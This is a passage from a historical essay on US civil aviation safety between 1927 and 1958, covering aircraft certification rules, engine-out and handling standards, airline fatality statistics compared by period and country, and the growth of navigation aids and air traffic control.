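| 30 June 1927 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
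| 30 June 1928 | 47 | 38 | 3 |
| 30 June 1929 | 170 | 123 | 10 |
| 15 January 1930 | 287 | 117 | 18 |

By the last period the Branch was approving a new type about every 1.7 days. If each application still took 57 days, about 34 would have been open at once.

The Branch's own shortage of money and staff probably held up approvals at first. In October 1927 it issued a handbook of minimum engineering standards, which let its engineers check each set of data against one list. Approvals later sped up, but not only because of the handbook, since a boom in aircraft building after Lindbergh's flight to Paris also brought in many more designs.

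The pace was less alarming than it sounds, partly because many of the approvals covered closely related designs. The 21 certificates issued in 1927 went to only 14 manufacturers, and two were for versions of Alexander's Eaglerock biplane with different wings. Most of the aircraft were also small and single-engined, with a type of structure that engineers understood well. The totals leave out applications that failed or went back for correction, so they can't show how strict the engineers were.

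Nobody could have searched 18 designs a month for unfamiliar dangers, but the Branch could check them for a known one. A compulsory strength calculation dealt with the weak wings that had led to the monoplane bans of 1912, but it came about fifteen years late.

Certification dealt less well with changes in an aircraft over time. The load factors applied to the structure "as when new". In 1931 a certified Fokker airliner lost a wing in Kansas, and suspicion fell on its wooden structure, where damp could weaken the glue. The owner had to inspect a licensed aircraft within the 24 hours before it flew and more thoroughly after every 100 hours, but a visual check could not find decay inside a sealed wing.

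Manufacturers who had wanted regulation soon asked for less of it. Clarence Young, MacCracken's deputy, succeeded him in October 1929 and then met 100 manufacturers and operators to discuss changes to the rules. Time's *Aeronautics* reported that the manufacturers wanted cheaper medical examinations for private pilots and lighter rules for student pilots, who were their prospective customers. They also asked the department to go back to inspecting and test-flying aircraft at their factories, which would make inspection more convenient but not end it.

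### Flying on after an engine failed

The 1927 rules contained little about performance. A designer divided the aircraft's weight in pounds by its horsepower and by its wing area in square feet. The aircraft passed if the product of the two results was no more than 200 and their sum no more than 30. A 3,000-pound aircraft with 200 horsepower and 300 square feet of wing has ratios of 15 and 10, which give a product of 150 and a sum of 25, so nobody had to measure its takeoff or climb. If an aircraft exceeded either limit, the rules required proof that it could take off within 1,000 feet, climb 250 feet in the first minute and stop within 1,000 feet of touching down.

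Nothing in those rules required an aircraft with several engines to keep flying on fewer. Extra engines make flying safer only if the aircraft can stay up when one fails. If each engine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, a twin that needs both engines is forced down about once in 500 flights, twice as often as a single-engined aircraft. A twin that can fly on one engine is forced down only when both fail, which happens about once in a million flights if failures are independent. A fast, heavy airliner also could not simply land in a farmer's field, as the airmail's slow biplanes could.

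An airline acted on this before the government did. In 1932 Transcontinental & Western Air (TWA) asked manufacturers for a three-engined airliner that could take off fully loaded on any two engines from any airport TWA used. Douglas offered the twin-engined DC-1, which would have to do the same on one engine. In a trial in September 1933, its crew cut an engine during takeoff at Winslow, Arizona, nearly 5,000 feet above sea level, and flew on to Albuquerque. Douglas developed the DC-2 and DC-3 from the DC-1.

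The federal rule followed in October 1934, when the Bureau of Air Commerce (formerly the Aeronautics Branch) sharply restricted airlines' use of single-engined aircraft to carry passengers at night or over rough country. The DC-2 had entered service that spring, so regulators were making standard what the best new aircraft could already do, which made the rule practical. The rule also drove several fast single-engined airliners off the main routes.

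In the 1940s the Civil Aeronautics Board, which now wrote the safety rules, turned the idea into a detailed standard for large airliners, Part 4b of the Civil Air Regulations. The Federal Register (1950) lists a full revision of it that June. Part 4b set requirements for an engine failure during takeoff, based on a critical speed. If the engine failed below that speed, the pilot had to have enough runway left to stop. If it failed above that speed, the aircraft had to be able to continue and clear a 50-foot obstacle. An airline dispatcher then had to limit the load to what the runway allowed, so the same airliner could legally carry more from a long runway than from a short one.

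The aircraft also had to be able to climb with an engine out. In the 1950s the requirement for flight along the route was

$$\text{rate of climb} \ge \left(0.06 - \frac{0.08}{N}\right) V^2$$

in feet per minute, where *N* is the number of engines and *V* is the stalling speed in mph with the aircraft set up for landing. A twin that stalled at 80 mph needed 128 feet per minute, and a four-engined airliner with the same stalling speed needed 256. An aircraft with four engines loses only a quarter of its power when one fails, so the rule asked more of it.

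Part 4b came before some types of aircraft and after others. Airlines kept flying hundreds of DC-3s, which had been approved in 1936 under older rules. For jets, the Board issued special performance rules in August 1957. By then Boeing had been flying the 707's prototype for three years and airlines had ordered the aircraft, but no American airline had yet carried a passenger in a jet.

### Turning good handling into numbers

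The 1927 rules listed "flying characteristics and qualities" as a factor but gave no measure for them. Inspectors could reject an aircraft that handled badly, but designers had no specific standard to meet. This gap was serious because loss of control had been one of the main causes of death in flying since before the First World War.

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the historian and engineer Walter Vincenti describes how engineers worked out numerical requirements for an aircraft's handling. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research body, had begun measuring control forces in flight around 1919, but nobody knew which measurements mattered to pilots. In the mid-1930s Edward Warner, an engineer advising Douglas on a large four-engined airliner, wrote a list of numerical requirements for its handling. One concerned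 a slow rise and fall that an aircraft can settle into if the pilot leaves the controls alone. When NACA's Hartley Soulé tested several aircraft, he found that this motion had almost no bearing on whether pilots liked them.

Robert Gilruth, also at NACA, continued this work with more aircraft. His team fitted instruments that recorded control movements, control forces and the aircraft's response, and compared the readings with pilots' opinions. They kept the measures that matched the opinions and that designers could act on. The best known is stick force per *g*, the extra pull that a pilot needs for each unit of load factor above 1. Gilruth's requirements, which NACA circulated in 1941, allowed up to 50 pounds per *g* in a transport or heavy bomber and 6 in a fighter. They also required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the highest load factor that the aircraft could safely take.

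For an airliner with a limit load factor of 2.5, the load factor can safely increase by at most 1.5, so the pull at that limit should be between 30 and 75 pounds. With a heavier control, a pilot might not be strong enough to pull out of a dive. A lighter one might let a startled pilot overstress the wings, so handling had become part of the protection against structural failure.

The armed forces wrote requirements of this kind into their specifications during the war, and civil rules also came to include measurable tests. Part 4b, for example, required that an aircraft need a pull on the controls to stay below the speed at which the pilot had balanced it, and a push to stay above that speed. These standards came decades after the first deaths from loss of control and several years after the DC-3, but before the jet airliners. No government could have written the rule before engineers discovered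 what to measure, so the delay was not mainly a matter of political will.

### Britain's board and the Chicago Convention

Britain started with a government system much like the American one. An applicant sent the Air Ministry drawings and plans, and the ministry's pilots flew the aircraft, according to Wonders of World Aviation, a 1930s magazine. The ministry also accepted some statements from reputable firms. In 1937 it handed the technical work to a new Air Registration Board, whose members came from aircraft builders, operators and insurers or were independent. The minister still issued the certificates, on the board's advice.

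The model came from shipping, where private societies such as Lloyd's Register had long surveyed ships for insurers. American manufacturers helped to shape the rules and swore that their aircraft matched the approved design, whereas British manufacturers helped to run the body that judged their aircraft. Insurers were a partial check on the British manufacturers' influence, since they paid when aircraft crashed.

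Fifty-two states met in Chicago in 1944 to write a replacement for the Paris Convention. The Chicago Convention also required members to accept each other's certificates, but only if the standards behind them met an international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization was to set that minimum, and Warner, who had written the Douglas handling requirements, became the first president of its council. The organization adopted its airworthiness standards in March 1949, thirty years after the signatories in Paris had promised common ones.

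The convention again exempted existing designs, in this case any type whose prototype was submitted to a national authority for certification within three years of a new airworthiness standard. That grace period ran until March 1952. Britain certified the Comet in January 1952, so its approval rested on British requirements alone.

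## Did airline accident rates fall steadily from 1927 to 1958?

A passenger's risk of dying per mile on American airlines fell a long way between 1927 and 1958, but not steadily. From 1933, the first year with a usable annual figure, the rate rose in ten of the next 25 years, and it was no lower in 1938 than in 1933. Traffic grew from 3 million passenger-miles in 1927, the year the government issued its first type certificates, to more than 25 billion in 1958.

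The table covers domestic scheduled airlines. The government began publishing airline safety statistics in 1927, according to Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers* (2022), but the rates in the manufacturers' yearbooks start in 1938. The rates up to 1945 come from the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1957* (1957), and the later ones from *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1960* (1960), published by the same group after it became the Aerospace Industries Association. The rates for 1933 to 1937 are converted from the passenger-miles per death in Time (1940).

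| Year | Passenger-miles (millions) | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | Year | Passenger-miles (millions) | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 3 | – | 1943 | 1,634 | 1.3 |
| 1928 | 13 | – | 1944 | 2,178 | 2.2 |
| 1929 | 41 | – | 1945 | 3,363 | 2.2 |
| 1930 | 85 | – | 1946 | 5,948 | 1.2 |
| 1931 | 107 | – | 1947 | 6,110 | 3.2 |
| 1932 | 127 | – | 1948 | 5,981 | 1.3 |
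| 1933 | 175 | 4.5 | 1949 | 6,753 | 1.3 |
| 1934 | 190 | 9.1 | 1950 | 8,003 | 1.1 |
| 1935 | 316 | 4.8 | 1951 | 10,566 | 1.3 |
| 1936 | 439 | 10.0 | 1952 | 12,528 | 0.35 |
| 1937 | 412 | 8.3 | 1953 | 14,760 | 0.56 |
| 1938 | 480 | 4.5 | 1954 | 16,769 | 0.09 |
| 1939 | 683 | 1.2 | 1955 | 19,819 | 0.76 |
| 1940 | 1,052 | 3.0 | 1956 | 22,362 | 0.62 |
| 1941 | 1,385 | 2.3 | 1957 | 25,340 | 0.12 |
| 1942 | 1,418 | 3.7 | 1958 | 25,343 | 0.43 |

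The 1957 yearbook labels its rates as deaths per million passenger-miles, a misprint that Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1959* (1959) corrects. The mileage from 1937 onwards also leaves out passengers who flew free, so the apparent drop in traffic that year may not be real. The published rates seem to include those passengers, so multiplying a rate by the mileage in the table gives too few deaths (about 151 for 1955, when the actual number was 156). The death totals below that were calculated this way are probably 4 to 7 percent too low.

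### The years before 1933

Only scattered comparable figures survive from before 1933. Time magazine twice reported government figures as the odds for someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled aircraft. At the rates for the second half of 1929, that person could expect a crash in the 20th year and death in the 106th. At the rates for the first half of 1930, the crash would come in the 39th year and death in the 282nd.

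Those odds work out to one fatal crash per 1.06 million miles and then one per 2.82 million. These are probably miles flown by aircraft, because Time made the same calculation for sightseeing and joyriding, where nobody counted passenger-miles. If every fatal crash killed everyone on board, a passenger's risk was about 94 deaths per 100 million miles in late 1929 and 35 in early 1930. These are upper limits, and each depends on a small number of crashes. Still, the 1933 rate of 4.5 is so much lower that the decline was probably steepest in those first few years.

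### Worse again in the mid-1930s

The improvement then stopped. Time compared the government's accident reports for 1933 and 1934:

| | 1933 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 101 | 73 |
| Miles flown per accident | just over 500,000 | nearly 700,000 |
| Fatal accidents | 9 | 10 |
| Passengers killed | 8 | 21 |

Accidents of every kind became rarer, and there was only one more fatal accident, but more than twice as many passengers died. An official who looked at total accidents would have reported a good year. (The rate of 9.1 for 1934 implies 17 deaths and not 21, probably because four of the 21 died on international routes.)

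The rate recovered to 4.8 in 1935, then more than doubled to 10.0 in 1936 and was still 8.3 in 1937, which is why Time called both years far worse than 1933. Some of this could be luck. The average airliner in 1935 carried fewer than six passengers, yet a single crash that killed all of them would have added 1.8 to that year's rate. But roughly 80 passengers died in 1936 and 1937. If each fatal crash killed an average load, there were about a dozen such crashes, which is a lot to attribute to bad luck.

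American airlines became more dangerous per mile for several years while they were modernising quickly. They were bringing in better aircraft, the DC-2 and then the DC-3, and passenger traffic grew two and a half times between 1933 and 1936.

### The safe run of 1939 and 1940

In 1939 the rate fell to 1.2. A crash in Montana on 13 January killed two passengers, and one in Oklahoma on 26 March killed seven. No other passenger died on the domestic airlines that year, although they flew 423 million passenger-miles in the second half alone. The next passenger deaths came on 31 August 1940, when an airliner crashed in Virginia and killed all 25 people on board.

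The run without deaths reflected a real fall in risk since 1938, but probably a smaller one than it suggested. From July 1939 to the Virginia crash, the airlines flew roughly 1.1 billion passenger-miles. At the 1938 rate, that much flying would have killed about 50 passengers. With about nine passengers on an average flight, 50 deaths means five or six fatal crashes, and the chance of having none when five or six are expected is below 1 percent. But between 1939 and 1951 the rate averaged 1.7 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles. At that rate, the same flying would have brought about two fatal crashes, and the chance of having none would have been about one in eight.

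The run also covered only domestic routes. The 1957 yearbook lists a rate of 12.8 for US international airlines in 1939, on 72 million passenger-miles, which implies about nine deaths. Including them doubles the year's death toll and raises the combined rate from 1.2 to about 2.2.

### Two bad years in the 1940s

The rate rose to 3.0 in 1940 and 3.7 in 1942, then fell to 1.3 in 1943. In 1946 it was 1.2, the same as in 1939, but the airlines flew almost nine times as much as they had in 1939, and 75 passengers died on domestic routes.

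Time (1947) used slightly different figures for 1946. It counted 7 billion passenger-miles and 79 deaths, 75 in the United States and 4 overseas, and reported one death per 60 million passenger-miles. But 79 deaths over 7 billion passenger-miles is one per 89 million, and one per 60 million would need about 117 deaths. The yearbook's 1946 rate for US international airlines, 3.5 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles on 1.1 billion passenger-miles, comes to about 39 deaths. Adding those to the 75 domestic deaths gives 114, or one per 62 million. Time's rate was therefore probably right for the industry as a whole, and its count of overseas deaths too low.

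In 1947 the domestic rate jumped to 3.2. Traffic grew by only 3 percent, but the number of passengers killed rose from 75 to about 200. Three crashes in just over two weeks, in late May and June, killed about 145 people, including crew. The rate fell back to 1.3 the next year and stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 until 1951.

### A lower level, but no further decline

In 1952 the rate fell by almost three quarters, to 0.35, and it never went back above 0.8. But the average rose from 0.32 for 1952–1954 to 0.46 for 1955–1958.

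Rates for single years in the 1950s tell you very little. In 1957 the published rate was 0.12, and one more crash that killed an average load of 33 passengers would have added 0.13. After a much worse 1955, the Society of Actuaries' *Aviation Statistics* (1956), compiled for life insurers, reported that the very good 1954 result "now appears to have been a fluctuation". The 1955 figure was also unusual, because it included the bombing of an airliner that November. Leaving out the bombing lowers that year's death rate per hour, for all US scheduled airlines, by about a quarter.

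The whole series falls into three levels that don't overlap. The rate was never below 4.5 in 1933–38, stayed between 1.1 and 3.7 in 1939–51, and was never above 0.76 in 1952–58. The dividing years were chosen after looking at the numbers, and the rate also improved somewhat within the middle period, from about 2.3 during 1939–45 to 1.5 during 1946–51. Even so, a steady decline is a poor description of the record, because the rate fell about fourfold from each level to the next, in 1939 and again in 1952.

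| | 1933–38 | 1939–51 | 1952–58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-miles per year (millions) | 335 | 4,240 | 19,560 |
| Deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Deaths per million passengers carried | 29 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Deaths per year | 23 | 71 | 81 |

### The toll

Between the mid-1930s and the mid-1950s, deaths per unit of traffic fell 17-fold, but traffic grew 58-fold, so deaths per year rose about 3.5-fold.

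Most of the increase had happened by 1951, however. About 110 passengers a year died on domestic airlines in 1946–51 and about 81 a year in 1952–58, although the airlines flew almost three times as much in the later period. For those seven years American airlines passed even the strict version of the test, with fewer deaths despite more flying.

That result depends on stopping in 1958. Time (1960) reported that a record 294 passengers and crew died on scheduled US passenger flights in 1959, and that the death rate nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.73 per 100 million passenger-miles. (Its figure for 1958 is a little lower than the table's, probably because it includes international flights.) The new pure jets did not cause the increase, since they had no fatal accidents on scheduled service that year. Accidents involving US airlines of all kinds killed 499 people in 1960 and 261 in 1965, according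 to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

Worldwide, passenger deaths on scheduled airlines rose from 386 in 1952 to 629 in 1958, while the death rate per 100 million passenger-miles fell from 1.54 to 1.19. Press' *The Fatality Rate* (1960), an item in a New Zealand newspaper, reported these figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

### Counting by trip and by hour

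Because aircraft came to fly further and faster, the 17-fold improvement per mile is partly a product of the unit.

Most of the per-mile improvement remains when risk is measured per passenger trip. The risk per passenger carried fell from 29 in a million to 2.2 in a million, or about 13-fold. This is close to the per-mile improvement because the average domestic trip grew only from 415 miles in 1935 to 527 miles in 1958. A trip could include several flights, though, and passengers in 1935 probably landed more often on the way than passengers in 1958. If so, the risk per flight fell by less than 13-fold. The yearbooks don't give the number of landings per trip, so we can't tell how much less. The method of counting passengers also changed a little over the years, but not by enough to alter the result much.

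Speed made more difference. The average speed of domestic airliners rose from 155 mph in 1945 to 220 mph in 1958. No average is available for the 1930s, but if airliners then averaged 120 to 150 mph, the risk per passenger-hour fell about ten- to twelvefold between 1933–38 and 1952–58.

The lack of progress after 1952 is also clearer in the per-hour rates. The Society of Actuaries put domestic passenger deaths at 2.3 per million passenger-hours in 1948–51 and 1.0 in 1952–55. Its later report covering 1952 to 1964 found that the domestic rate was "fairly constant" from one four-year period to the next and averaged 1.1. Passengers in the first years of the jet age were therefore about as likely to die in an hour of flying as they had been in 1952, and per-mile rates improved after 1952 largely because each hour covered more miles. International accident rates for aircraft followed the same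 pattern. Fatal accidents fell from 1.92 per 100 million aircraft-miles in 1952 to 1.66 in 1958, but the rate per 100,000 hours was 0.35 in both years.

In 1952–55 the domestic scheduled airlines lost one first pilot for every 625,000 hours, including the pilot of the bombed aircraft. Flying for a living was therefore more than 400 times safer per hour than it had been for the airmail pilots of 1919.

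### The carriers outside the series

None of these series covers the irregular carriers, which sold flights without a fixed timetable and under lighter rules than the scheduled airlines. Many started after the Second World War with surplus military transports. The Society of Actuaries calculated rates for the larger ones, which flew aircraft of more than 12,500 pounds, and its report also gives rates for foreign scheduled airlines.

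| Passenger deaths per million passenger-hours | 1948–51 | 1952–55 |
|---|---|---|
| US scheduled airlines | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| US large irregular carriers | 21 | 8 |
| Other countries' scheduled airlines | 7.8 | 4.0 |

An hour on a large irregular carrier was about nine times as dangerous as an hour on a scheduled one in 1948–51 (21 divided by 2.3) and about seven times as dangerous in 1952–55.

Irregular carriers flew about 7 percent of American passenger-miles in 1948–51 but had nearly 40 percent of the passenger deaths. Their 301 deaths imply about 2.9 billion passenger-miles, at 21 deaths per million hours and the 200 mph that the actuaries assumed. The scheduled airlines flew about 40 billion. Counting the irregular carriers raises the American death rate per mile for those years by about half. The scheduled airlines' improving safety record did not apply to passengers who bought cheap tickets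 on irregular carriers.

The lighter rules are one obvious explanation among several. Surplus aircraft were old and often poorly suited to carrying passengers, the companies had little money, and crews knew each airport less well because they flew to a different one each week. The rate is also based on only 15 deaths among these carriers' first pilots in 1948–51, so a few more or fewer crashes would have changed it noticeably.

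In the actuaries' report, first pilots on irregular carriers also died about nine times as often per hour as those on scheduled airlines, so a few unusually full aircraft don't explain the gap. For 1953–55, the actuaries found no significant difference between the irregular carriers' public flights and the flights they made under contract to the armed forces. That suggests the trouble lay in the companies (their aircraft, crews and ways of working) more than in the type of service they sold. It doesn't show what stricter rules would have achieved, since they might have changed all of those things or closed the companies down.

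Private flying was far more dangerous than either. In 1952–54, pilots flying for pleasure died about 60 times as often per hour as first pilots on domestic scheduled airlines.

### Other countries' airlines

The actuaries also compared scheduled airlines by country for 1950–55, using accident records that a London firm had compiled. The table's two columns of ratios come from their totals.

| Airlines | Passenger-miles (millions) | Passenger deaths | Deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | Compared with US |
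|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 105,875 | 758 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Canada | 4,930 | 63 | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 7,557 | 207 | 2.74 | 3.8 |
| Other European | 20,066 | 568 | 2.83 | 4.0 |
| All other | 17,276 | 511 | 2.96 | 4.1 |

British and other European airlines killed almost four times as many passengers per mile as American ones. Britain had regulated its airlines for longer than the United States, so regulating earlier was not enough to produce a lower death rate. The actuaries saw no important differences among the countries outside North America, despite their different governments and rules.

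Part of the gap comes from measuring the rates per mile, but the gap remains large per hour or per trip. The actuaries assumed that foreign airlines averaged 175 mph, and their American figures imply about 210, so the European rate per hour of flying was about 3.3 times the American one. Trips outside the United States were also a little shorter, at about 500 miles in 1953 against 580 on American airlines, which would reduce a fourfold gap per mile to about 3.4 times per trip.

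Several other differences could explain the remaining gap. American airlines flew mostly over one country with a dense network of radio aids and large airports, and had enough traffic to pay for new aircraft. European airlines had to rebuild after the war with whatever aircraft they could get, and flew long routes to Africa and Asia with little help from the ground. Chance also matters more for smaller industries, and the British total of 207 came from relatively few crashes, including those of the early Comet jets. Deliberate attacks raised the foreign rate too, especially in 1955, but excluding them only lowers it from 4.0 to 3.7 deaths per million hours over 1952–55.

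The foreign and American rates per hour both halved between 1948–51 and 1952–55, so the foreign airlines stayed about three and a half times as dangerous. They had still not caught up by 1958. That year American airlines flew about 31 billion of the world's 53 billion passenger-miles at a rate of 0.38. The world rate was 1.19, so the other airlines must have averaged about 2.4, or six times the American rate, though 1958 was a better year for the American airlines than 1959.

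## Did navigation aids and air traffic control lead traffic or trail it?

The network of lights, radio beams and weather stations along American air routes is one likely reason American airlines were safer than foreign ones. The government had built the core of this network by 1931, when few people flew, so navigation aids led traffic in those years. Air traffic control, the ground service that keeps aircraft apart, began early enough, in 1935, but fell well behind traffic after 1945.

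### Lights, weather reports and radio beams

Most pilots in the early 1920s had only a magnetic compass to navigate by. They flew 200 to 500 feet above the ground and followed roads and railways, according to a short FAA history, so darkness or low cloud could leave them lost.

The beacons that the Post Office put up for the night mail grew into a national network. When the Post Office handed its transcontinental airway to the Commerce Department in July 1927, the route had 92 intermediate fields for emergency landings and 518 beacons, about one for every four lighted miles. Lights then covered 4,121 miles of airway nationwide, and the Post Office had installed the lights on about half of those miles.

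Lights did not help in cloud, and pilots could not learn about the weather ahead from them. Stations along the airway collected weather reports and passed them on by radiotelegraph, and from July 1928 by teletype, which printed text typed at another station. At first the reports helped only pilots who had not yet taken off. By January 1929 three stations were also reading them out every hour to aircraft in flight, so a pilot could learn of fog at his destination while he still had enough fuel to go elsewhere.

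The radio range guided pilots who could not see the ground. Each station sent the Morse letter A (dot-dash) into two opposite quarters of the sky and N (dash-dot) into the other two. Along the four lines where the signals were equally strong, the dots and dashes of one letter filled the gaps in the other, and the pilot heard a steady tone. If the plane drifted off the line, one letter grew louder. The early antennas gave false courses at night, and the government began replacing them in the year to June 1933. Most stations also could not send the beam and a voice weather report at the same time until a conversion programme that started in 1937.

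The table, from the FAA chronology, shows how the network grew.

| Date | The network |
|---|---|
| June 1927 | 4,121 miles of lighted airway |
| January 1929 | Lights all the way from New York to San Francisco |
| June 1929 | Seven standard radio ranges, with a continuous course from Omaha to New York |
| February 1931 | Radio ranges all the way from San Francisco to New York |
| June 1933 | 68 radio communication stations |
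| June 1938 | 165 range and broadcast stations, 6 of them able to send beam and voice together |
| October 1938 | 21,790 miles of weather teletype, reaching 45 of the 48 states |

### What Doolittle's blind flight proved

A radio range could bring a pilot close to an airport, but he still had to see the runway to land. On 24 September 1929 an army pilot, Lieutenant James Doolittle, took off from Mitchel Field in New York, flew a set course and landed, all from a cockpit covered by a hood. A radio range lined up with the runway gave him his direction, and radio markers showed how far away the runway was. A sensitive altimeter measured his height. Two gyroscopic instruments, a direction indicator and an artificial horizon, showed where the aircraft was pointing and whether its wings were level. A pilot in cloud needs such instruments because he can't reliably feel that he is turning.

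Doolittle's flight proved that instruments and radio signals could replace the view from the cockpit in every phase of a flight, but not that an airline could do this every day. A check pilot sat in the aircraft ready to take over, and Doolittle was flying for a research programme paid for by the Guggenheim Fund, a private foundation. Another army pilot flew blind without a check pilot in May 1932. The government chose a standard blind-landing system only in September 1934, and the airline rules that took effect the next month still set a minimum cloud height for landing at each airport.

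The first ability airlines gained was cruising in cloud. From January 1933, every pilot on a scheduled interstate passenger flight had to hold a rating that tested his use of instruments and radio aids, and 330 pilots had qualified by the deadline.

### Did the aids make airline growth possible?

The strongest evidence that navigation aids led passenger traffic comes from night flying. In July 1929 Transcontinental Air Transport began a 48-hour coast-to-coast service that carried passengers by plane during the day and by train at night, although the airway was already lit from end to end. Its successor, TWA, replaced the trains with an all-air service in October 1930. Mail pilots had been flying at night for six years by then, so airlines began carrying passengers at night well after the lights had proved reliable for mail.

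The government also made airline growth depend on navigation aids. Under regulations of May 1930, an airline needed a certificate to carry passengers between states, and its routes had to have whatever aids the Commerce Department thought necessary. Passenger traffic tripled between 1929 and 1932.

The aids explain only part of that growth, because airlines also had mail payments and better aircraft. But no airline could have kept a dependable overnight timetable on unlit routes, or any timetable in cloudy weather if its pilots had to see the ground. Of all the safeguards in these decades, the airways come closest to meeting the test for having enabled growth.

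### Was the gain spent on flying in worse weather?

An airline with better equipment can make the same flights more safely or make flights it used to cancel. Suppose it schedules 100 flights, 80 in clear weather and 20 in cloud. A clear-weather flight has a 10-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. A flight in cloud has a 200-in-a-million chance without radio aids and a 40-in-a-million chance with them. Without the aids, the airline flies only 5 of the 20 cloudy flights, and its average risk is 21 in a million. If it installs them and flies the same 85 flights, the risk falls to 12 in a million. If it flies all 100, the risk falls only to 16 in a million, about a quarter below where it started, because more of its flights are now in cloud.

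These numbers are invented, and the airlines' published death rates for the 1930s can't supply real ones because they combine flights in all weathers. Indirect evidence suggests that airlines did use up part of the safety gain by flying more in bad weather. By November 1935 there was so much instrument flying on the airways that Eugene Vidal, the head of the Bureau of Air Commerce, temporarily banned everyone except airlines from flying on instruments within 25 miles of a radio beam or an airline airport. The death rate also rose in the mid-1930s, after airline pilots had to qualify on instruments.

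One crash shows that flights had come to depend on help from the ground. In May 1935 a TWA DC-2 crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people on board, including Senator Bronson Cutting. The Bureau blamed a failure to forecast dangerous weather and misjudgments by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. A Senate committee blamed faulty navigation aids, which the Bureau itself ran.

Another explanation for the bad years is that the government stopped improving the airways. The aviation budget had reached $10.4 million in the 1932 fiscal year, but the Depression cut actual spending to $5.2 million two years later. The Bureau's predecessor halved the wattage of the rotating beacons to save about $75,000 a year. Work on the airways nearly stopped until July 1937, while passenger traffic more than tripled between 1932 and 1936. So the network that had led traffic in 1931 was probably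 trailing it by 1936. Worse weather and missing equipment could both have raised the death rate, and the figures can't separate their effects.

### The airlines set up the first control centres

Radio ranges also created a new danger by drawing aircraft onto the same narrow lines, where pilots in cloud could not see each other. Airport control towers could not solve this, because they handled only the traffic near the field. Cleveland had a tower with radio by 1930, and about 20 cities copied it over the next five years.

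Two weeks after his ban, Vidal met the airlines and other airway users in Washington. They agreed that the Bureau should control traffic along the airways, but it had no money to do so. Vidal persuaded the airlines to start the work themselves and promised to take over within 90 to 120 days. A group of airlines opened a centre at Newark on 1 December 1935, and centres in Chicago and Cleveland followed in April and June 1936. Vidal obtained $175,000 from Congress, and the Bureau took over all three centres on 6 July 1936, almost eight months after the meeting.

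The controllers had no direct radio link with aircraft. They telephoned airline dispatchers, radio operators and airport towers, and moved small boat-shaped weights across a map to mark each aircraft's estimated position. They worked out in their heads whether two flights would reach the same place at the same time. In August 1936 the Bureau required any pilot who planned to fly on instruments along an airway to have an instrument rating, a two-way radio and a flight plan. Hardly any private pilots had the rating, so the rule kept most of them off the airlines' routes in bad weather.

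This was later than the Bureau had planned but early for an aviation safety measure. Vidal acted because traffic was growing, and the chronology mentions no collision that forced him to. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *CAB Midair Collisions Report* (2022), a 1961 record now online, lists no midair collision involving an airliner from 1938 to 1941, although passenger traffic nearly tripled. Collisions might have been rare anyway with so few aircraft flying, but control seems to have kept pace with traffic in these years.

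### After 1945

American air traffic more than doubled between the end of World War II and 1956, and the passenger-miles flown by domestic airlines rose more than sixfold. Radar came to cover the areas around large airports, but between airports controllers still worked from position reports and estimates. Edward Curtis, President Eisenhower's adviser on aviation facilities, concluded in 1957 that apart from airport radar the system was much the same as the one devised for the DC-3, which cruised at about 160 mph.

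The collision record shows the effect. The rates below are the number of passengers killed on airliners in the Board's list (80 in 1939–51 and 176 in 1952–58) divided by the domestic airlines' traffic. Deaths in all other accidents are the total minus these.

| Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | 1939–51 | 1952–58 |
|---|---|---|
| Midair collisions | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All other accidents | 1.5 | 0.29 |

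The risk per mile of dying in a collision barely changed, while the risk from all other accidents fell about fivefold. Collisions caused about 9 percent of passenger deaths in the earlier period and about 30 percent in the later one. The comparison depends heavily on a few disasters, because one collision in 1956 killed 117 of the 176 passengers who died in collisions in the later period. Without it, the collision rate would have fallen to about 0.04, a threefold improvement but still smaller than the improvement in other accidents.

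Of the 32 collisions that involved airliners between 1938 and 1960, 27 occurred in generally good visibility. Controllers kept aircraft apart in cloud, but pilots in clear air had to look out for each other under a principle called "see and be seen". The other aircraft was private in 19 of the 32 collisions and military in 8.

The government had a plan for better navigation, though not for controlling every flight. In 1948 a committee recommended replacing the old radio ranges with new stations called VORs. A VOR gives the pilot his bearing from the station in any direction, so he isn't limited to a range's four lines, and a companion device gives his distance. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an account of the 1956 collision, gives several reasons for the plan's delay. Funding for the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which ran the airways, fell in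 the early 1950s. The armed forces wanted a different system, TACAN, and airlines put off buying equipment until they knew which system would be adopted.

Private pilots also resisted stricter control because they feared that automatic control would drive them out of the sky. They flew 70 percent of civil hours and owned almost all of the country's 59,000 civil aircraft, but only 9 percent of pilots had the instrument rating needed on fully controlled airways, according to Time's *The Shrinking Air*.

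### The warnings

In 1953 a report by the Commerce Department's undersecretary for transportation found that the government was doing an effective job on air safety. Two years later many people in aviation disagreed. Time reported that pilots estimated four near-misses a day on commercial flights, and that the Air Force and the airlines considered the control system hopelessly obsolete. They wanted an almost fully automatic one, costing about $1 billion. The CAA proposed spending $916 million over five years on a less ambitious design.

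The CAA's head, Frederick Lee, lost his job around this time. Time magazine reported that he resigned, but Aviation Week (1956) reported that the Commerce undersecretary defended Lee's "firing" and opposed a separate aviation agency.

Eisenhower's advisers had already asked for an outside study. The *Report of Aviation Facilities Study Group to the Budget Bureau* (31 December 1955), by a group under the banker William Barclay Harding, found that the need for better traffic management had reached critical proportions. In February 1956 the director of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, said that nothing worse could happen to aviation than a fatal collision between two large airliners. Eisenhower appointed Curtis to draw up a plan on 1 March, four months before the Grand Canyon collision.

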